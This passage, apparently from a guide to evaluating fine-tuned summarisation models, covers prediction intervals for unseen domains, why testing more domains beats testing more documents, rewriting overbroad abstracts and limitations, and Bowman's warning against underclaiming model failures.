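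The team should check format by counting empty, unfinished and unreadable answers in every domain, before and after the change. For summaries, it should also compare lengths and ask people who know the domain to check a sample of the judge's decisions. A second judge is easy to add. Lumer and colleagues, who tested prompts on topics absent from tuning, rescored 12 tasks with another company's model and found that the gain persisted.

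To reduce contamination, a team can test on documents that appeared after the base model's release. If that is impossible, the team can at least check whether the model can complete the test documents from memory.

Finally, the team should try a simple hand-written prompt on the untuned model. For medical notes, the prompt might be "list the diagnosis, current drugs and follow-up appointments". If a version adapted to manuals raises the manuals score by 6 points, the 5-point gain from tuning is no reason to tune the model.

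### Predicting the change in a fourth domain

The company has results for three target domains and wants to predict the change in a fourth, such as insurance claims. If it treats the three domains as a sample, it can calculate a 95% prediction interval:

prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of domains, s is the standard deviation of their changes, and t is a multiplier from standard tables that allows for estimating s from so few results. The calculation has four steps:

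1. The mean change is (2 − 4 + 5) / 3 = +1.
2. The three results differ from the mean by 1, −5 and 4, so s = √[(1 + 25 + 16) / 2] = √21, or about 4.58.
3. For three results, t is 4.30.
4. The margin is 4.30 × 4.58 × √(4/3), or about 22.8.

The interval therefore runs from about −22 to +24, so the company can't even predict whether tuning will help or harm the summaries of insurance claims.

A confidence interval for the mean is narrower, from about −10 to +12, but it concerns the average over many domains, and an insurer cares about only one. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) makes the same distinction for medical research. It combines 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The confidence interval for the average deficit was clearly above zero, from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The prediction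 interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so a new setting might show no deficit.

The company's calculation assumes that changes across domains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which three results are far too few to check. It also assumes that all four domains are random draws from the same population, but the company probably chose news, medical notes and manuals because they were easy to get.

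Higgins and colleagues rely on a weaker condition called exchangeability, which requires that nobody, before seeing the results, has grounds to expect a larger effect in one setting than another. That may be reasonable for insurance claims, but not for employment judgments, which resemble the training data much more closely.

Dropping the normality assumption doesn't help much. If the domains are exchangeable, a fourth result has only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three, here −4 and +5. Reaching 95% would take 39 domains. A claim of general improvement needs fewer domains. If 19 randomly chosen domains all improve, the next has at most a 5% chance of doing worse than every one of them.

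The limits of −22 and +24 also depend on the formula. Higgins and colleagues separate real differences between settings from sampling error, and use a larger multiplier. With only three domains, their method gives an interval from roughly −65 to +67. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes their larger multiplier as an ad hoc modification.

Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, used simulations to compare several methods of calculating these intervals. With few studies, most intervals covered nearly all the true effects, but some covered far fewer than 95%. The 95% figure is an average over many intervals, so a single interval from three results deserves little trust. By any of these methods, though, the company can't predict the direction of the next change.

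### Why more test documents hardly help

The measured changes vary for two reasons. Tuning really does affect some domains more than others, and each average depends partly on which documents the company happened to test. With m documents per domain:

variance of measured changes = variance of true changes + 30² / m

Suppose the true changes have a variance of 20. With 1,000 documents per domain, sampling adds only 0.9, for a total close to the 21 in the example. These are the typical margins for predicting another domain:

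| Target domains | Documents in each | Total documents | Margin of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | ±26.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | ±22.7 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | ±22.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±12.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | ±10.8 |

A thousand documents spread over ten domains give a much better prediction than 30,000 documents from three. Extra documents reduce only the sampling error, which is already small.

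Testing more domains also has a limit, because the effect of tuning really does differ between domains. If the true changes average +1 point with a variance of 20, tuning makes about 41% of domains worse. "Improves summaries in general" would then be misleading however many domains the company tested. The company could truthfully say that tuning helps slightly on average, but it would need to test more than 80 domains to distinguish an average gain of 1 point from zero.

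A team with only one target domain can't estimate this variation. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences* that researchers should think about such variation even when they have data from a single experiment. The company would then treat one good result on manuals as one draw from an unknown range.

### Rewriting the abstract and the limitation

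An overbroad abstract might include this sentence:

> Our fine-tuning method produces a stronger summariser that generalises well beyond the legal domain.

The company's results support a more exact version:

> Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter model on 4,000 contract judgments raised its summary score by 12 points on new contract judgments (95% interval 10 to 14). Its score rose by 2 points on news (0 to 4) and 5 points on manuals (3 to 7), but fell by 4 points on medical notes (2 to 6).

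The new version is longer, but a hospital reading it would know not to use the summariser. If the abstract has room for only one short sentence, "improves summaries of contract judgments and manuals but worsens those of medical notes" keeps the most important facts.

Vague limitations need the same treatment. Here is a typical one:

> Our method may not generalise to all domains, and we leave broader evaluation to future work.

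This would be true of almost any method. It also describes as a possibility something that the company has already observed. A better version would be:

> The method made summaries of medical notes worse, and we do not know why. We tested one base model and only English documents. Lawyers checked the model judge on contract judgments, but nobody checked it on the other three kinds of document. Three target domains are too few to predict the change in a fourth.

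The admission about the judge affects how far the other numbers can be trusted. If the judge penalises short lists, the loss on medical notes might disappear with doctors as judges.

### Failures need limits too

An author can also be too pessimistic. Bowman (2021) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often respond to hype by presenting the failures of old or weak models as limits of the technology.

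One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang added text to reading-comprehension passages. The added text misled models but not people. On one version of the test, the best system they studied scored 39, compared with 81 on the original passages. By 2019, XLNet scored 69 on the altered passages and 89 on the originals, yet later papers cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. XLNet still lost 20 points on the altered passages, but its error rate on them was about half that of the older system.

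Delays in research make this mistake easy to make. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models, all from one 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which was released in 2018. BERT scored slightly below chance on one test of common-sense reasoning, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Some tests also guarantee failure. If people write questions specifically to defeat a model and keep only those it gets wrong, that model will score zero however capable it is. Such a test can reveal weaknesses, but the score can't measure overall ability.

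Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The claim "Reinforcement learning on maths doesn't transfer" leaves out all three details. Hu and colleagues' main maths run supports the narrower claim that such training slightly lowered the average score outside maths in one model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model was far less capable than the best available, and the benchmarks weren't designed to trick it.

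Bowman applies the rule only to failures, arguing that developers usually check whether successes carry over to new models but rarely recheck failures. For claims about transfer, the rule should cover successes too, because developers may confirm that a new model is good at programming without checking whether maths training still improves its programming.

Underclaiming causes practical problems. A hospital that finds a summariser useful will have little reason to trust researchers who say such systems can't understand medicine, and may ignore the same researchers' accurate warnings about bias. Bowman also worries that people who underestimate current systems will prepare badly for more capable ones.

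The company's prediction interval of −22 to +24 gives no more support to the claim that the method doesn't generalise than to the claim that it does.

A newer model may still have the same weakness. If a developer answers a documented failure with "our latest model is much better", that claim is untested until someone repeats the test on the new model.

### What small groups can afford

Testing across many domains can be fairly cheap, but the full design is still beyond the budget of many university teams. For example, a study might compare four versions of each of three base models: two from separate training runs, one with the original prompt and one with a hand-written prompt. Testing these 12 systems on 100 documents in each of ten domains requires 12,000 summaries, which language models can write and grade at fairly low cost. The six training runs may cost much more, as may obtaining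 confidential medical notes and finding experts in ten fields to check the language model's grading.

Using only 100 documents per domain also raises the margin of error for each domain from about 2 points to 6, so the company could no longer be confident that performance on medical notes had got worse. A sensible compromise is to test a small sample from many domains, then collect more documents wherever there are signs of harm. The second test should use new documents, because the domains that look worst in the first round will include some that scored badly by chance.

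Researchers have tried to make testing more efficient by selecting small, informative subsets of existing benchmarks. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that subsets chosen from a whole benchmark predicted comparisons between models almost as well on new questions from that benchmark as on the original ones. Subsets chosen separately for each subtask did slightly worse. Using small subsets could make it easier to cover many domains, but the new questions came from the same tasks, so the subsets can't replace tests in other domains.

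A team can also predict a model's score on a benchmark without running the benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this with scores from other benchmarks and other models. Its 95% intervals are typically around 36 to 39 points wide. Such predictions might help a team decide which tests to run first, but they are too imprecise to detect a loss of 4 points.

A small group's cheapest option is to make a narrower claim. Results from one base model and one dataset can be useful, as long as the group doesn't overstate them in the title and abstract. The group can also publish its tuned model, test documents and individual scores. A hospital could then run the medical test itself, and other researchers could test additional base models and domains that the first group couldn't afford to include.

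This works only if reviewers accept narrow claims. If they expect every paper to show general improvement, groups with little money must choose between exaggerating and not publishing, while large companies can pay for the extra tests. Reviewers can avoid this by following ACL Rolling Review's rule and asking for tests on more domains only when a paper's claim extends to them.
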